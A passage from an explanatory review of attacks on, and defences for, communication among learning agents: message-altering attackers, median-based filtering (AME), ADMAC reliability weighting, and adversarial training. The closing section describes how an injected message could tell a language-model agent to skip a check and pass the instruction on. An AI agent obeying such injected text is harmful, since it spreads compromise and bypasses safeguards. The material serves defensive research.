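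To prepare for this, Xue and colleagues treated attack and defence as a game. They repeatedly trained a new attacker against the existing filters and a new filter against the existing attackers, then combined the filters in the proportions that gave the best worst-case result. This raised the expected score from 40.7 to 41.8 in the easier hunt and from 31.9 to 35.4 in the harder one. The method helped in every task they tried, but the gains were modest given the extra training required.

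Recovering the original message from a false one is also difficult in principle. Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Communicative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Active Defense*, point out that a useful message contains something the receiver doesn't know. If an attacker replaces it completely, the receiver has little to reconstruct it from. The filter can probably do better when the attacker makes limited changes, as Xue and colleagues' attacker had a reason to do.

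### Messages that matter more than others

Some teams rely heavily on a few links, but counting altered messages gives every message equal weight. In *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied agents that learn when to contact each other. In a team playing the strategy game StarCraft II, 30 percent of the links carried nearly 70 percent of the messages.

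Ma and colleagues used adversarial training to spread communication more evenly across a team of agents. They trained an opponent to block as few links as possible, choosing those whose loss hurt the team most. The agents then trained against this opponent and had to find other ways to share information. In StarCraft, the average number of messages per link hardly changed, but the variation between links fell by about a third.

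The table shows the percentage of tasks completed by teams that used one particular communication method, called T2MAC.

| Defence | StarCraft, no attack | StarCraft, learned attack | Navigation, learned attack | Traffic, learned attack | Hunt, learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 27.8 | 30.1 | 45.8 | 37.9 |
| AME | 82.2 | 37.6 | 42.4 | 50.8 | 40.5 |
| Xue and colleagues' method | 80.9 | 33.2 | 39.8 | 47.4 | 38.2 |
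| Training with blocked links | 83.7 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 70.4 | 66.3 |

The training opponent only blocked messages, but the improvement carried over to attackers that altered them. This is encouraging because adversarial training often protects only against the attack used in training. The StarCraft team still lost more than a quarter of its normal success rate.

Ma and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from AME than Sun and colleagues did. The uneven communication may explain part of the difference. If two teammates provide most of the useful information and the attacker alters their messages, the honest majority has little to contribute. As in most such comparisons, Ma and colleagues also tested the older defences themselves, and may have tuned them less carefully than their own method.

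*Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) assumes an attacker who knows the agents' networks and can calculate how strongly each incoming message affects an agent's choice. The attacker then selects the most influential messages, the agent most sensitive to them and the moments when that sensitivity is high.

Standen and colleagues also changed the attacker's goal. They pushed the victim towards actions that it normally rates as bad, whereas many earlier attacks only made it choose a different action. A different action may do no harm, because an agent can often reach its destination equally well by turning left or right. The worst action does the most damage but is also the hardest to induce, so one version of the attack balances damage against difficulty.

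The combined method did the most damage in half of the 30 test scenarios, where it outperformed other attacks by an average of 42 percent. It did better in more complex environments and when agents shared everything they observed. Selecting the most influential messages was at least as effective as picking messages at random in almost every scenario.

In some cases, though, the attacked team did better than the team that wasn't attacked. Standen and colleagues conclude that these agents weren't as well trained as the method assumes. An agent that rates its options wrongly can benefit when an attacker steers it away from the one it rates highest. A test with badly trained agents could therefore make a system look more robust than it is.

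This attack also resembles adversarial examples more closely, because it makes small changes, limited in total size, to a few selected messages. An attacker can combine the two approaches to avoid detection. Designers can use the same calculation before deployment to find which links need the most protection.

### When most senders are wrong

Sun and colleagues consider an honest majority realistic because an attacker needs effort to take over each additional link, and hardware failures usually affect only some of the messages. Both reasons depend on the senders failing separately.

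Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of taking over each of nine teammates. If each attempt is independent, the attacker takes over a majority, five or more, about 0.09 percent of the time. If instead all nine run the same software, and the attacker has a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw that gives control of them all, the chance of taking over a majority is 10 percent, more than a hundred times higher. The average number of hijacked teammates is 0.9 in both cases.

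AME with pairs allows only two altered messages, a stricter limit than a simple majority. Even if the attempts were independent, the attacker would alter three or more about 5 percent of the time.

Shared causes are common in the other systems too, such as the ageing batteries in the Intel laboratory, and a Sybil attack needs only one hijacked member. Trained agents add another shared weakness because they often use copies of the same network, as Sun and colleagues' agents did in the two main tasks. An attacker who has learned to mislead one agent can presumably mislead the others in similar situations.

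### When only one sender knows

An honest majority can also be wrong because it lacks information. Suppose only one of nine teammates has found the target. Of the 36 possible pairs of teammates, 8 include the informed one. The other 28 have no information about the target and can outvote those 8, in which case AME disregards the only useful message, as it would a false one.

Yu and colleagues tested this with teams of five. In one task, each agent knows the location of a treasure that it can't collect itself, so the others depend on its message. In another, the first agent to find the prey can tell the rest where it is. AME gave some protection against attacks but performed poorly when there was no attack. The researchers think this is because AME keeps agents from using "exclusive information".

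The small size of the teams probably made this worse. An agent in a team of five receives four messages. If one is false, only three of the six possible pairs of messages exclude it, which is not a majority. The median guarantee therefore holds only if the agent considers one message at a time. If only one teammate knows where the treasure is, three of the four suggestions come from teammates who don't.

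In the strongest attacks, Yu and colleagues altered each message with 30 percent probability. At least two of the four messages would then be false about 35 percent of the time, which breaks Sun and colleagues' assumption. This makes the comparison under attack somewhat unfair to AME, but it doesn't explain why AME did badly without an attack.

Yu and colleagues' own method, ADMAC, judges each message by what the receiver already knows. If a message gives the target's location but the agent has just searched there and found nothing, the agent has a good reason to doubt it. A second network estimates the reliability $w_j$ of each message on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent then scores its possible actions with

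$$v = f_{\text{own}}(h) + \sum_j w_j\, f_{\text{message}}(o, m_j),$$

where $h$ is its memory of past and present observations and $o$ is its current observation. Each $f$ gives one score per action, and higher scores make an action more likely. A message with a reliability of zero has no effect, while one informed teammate can still decide the outcome if the agent trusts the message.

ADMAC had the best overall results of the four methods tested, even though it was trained on attacks that generated false messages differently from those in the tests. But its reliability estimates were least accurate in the treasure task, where their precision (the share of positive judgements that are correct) was 0.76, compared with 0.86 in a version of the food task. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method also becomes less robust when messages contain unique information.

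If only one teammate has seen something, the receiving agent has little to check the message against. It might use the message only for actions it can easily reverse, such as flying closer to look. The team could also send a second agent to the same place, but it would then cover less ground.

### Agents that exchange text

None of these experiments used AI agents built on language models, which send each other ordinary sentences. The networks in Sun and colleagues' two main tasks had only two hidden layers of 64 units each, so we can't infer from their results how often a false sentence would mislead a large language model.

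The threat model carries over easily because it allows any content in the altered messages. Sun and colleagues give a changed word in a sentence as one example, and suggest that AME could combine information from several websites or questionnaires when some of them are malicious. A language model could likewise answer a yes-or-no question from several small subsets of the messages and take the majority answer. The method is harder to apply to a report or a computer program, because 36 different texts have no obvious median. Running a large model 36 times for each decision would also be expensive.

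The way language-model agents divide their work may be a bigger obstacle. If one agent writes a plan, another carries it out and a third checks the result, each may receive only one message. The guarantee holds only when fewer than half of the messages an agent receives are false, so it doesn't cover an agent whose only message is false. Adding more agents helps only if they have separate sources of information. Five copies of the same model that have read the same false web page may well all give the same wrong answer.

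Text can contain instructions as well as information. A false message could tell the receiver to skip a check or to pass the same instruction on to other agents. If the agents complied, one altered message could produce several more from agents that nobody had hijacked. Limiting which instructions an agent accepts from its teammates would address this problem more directly than a vote.
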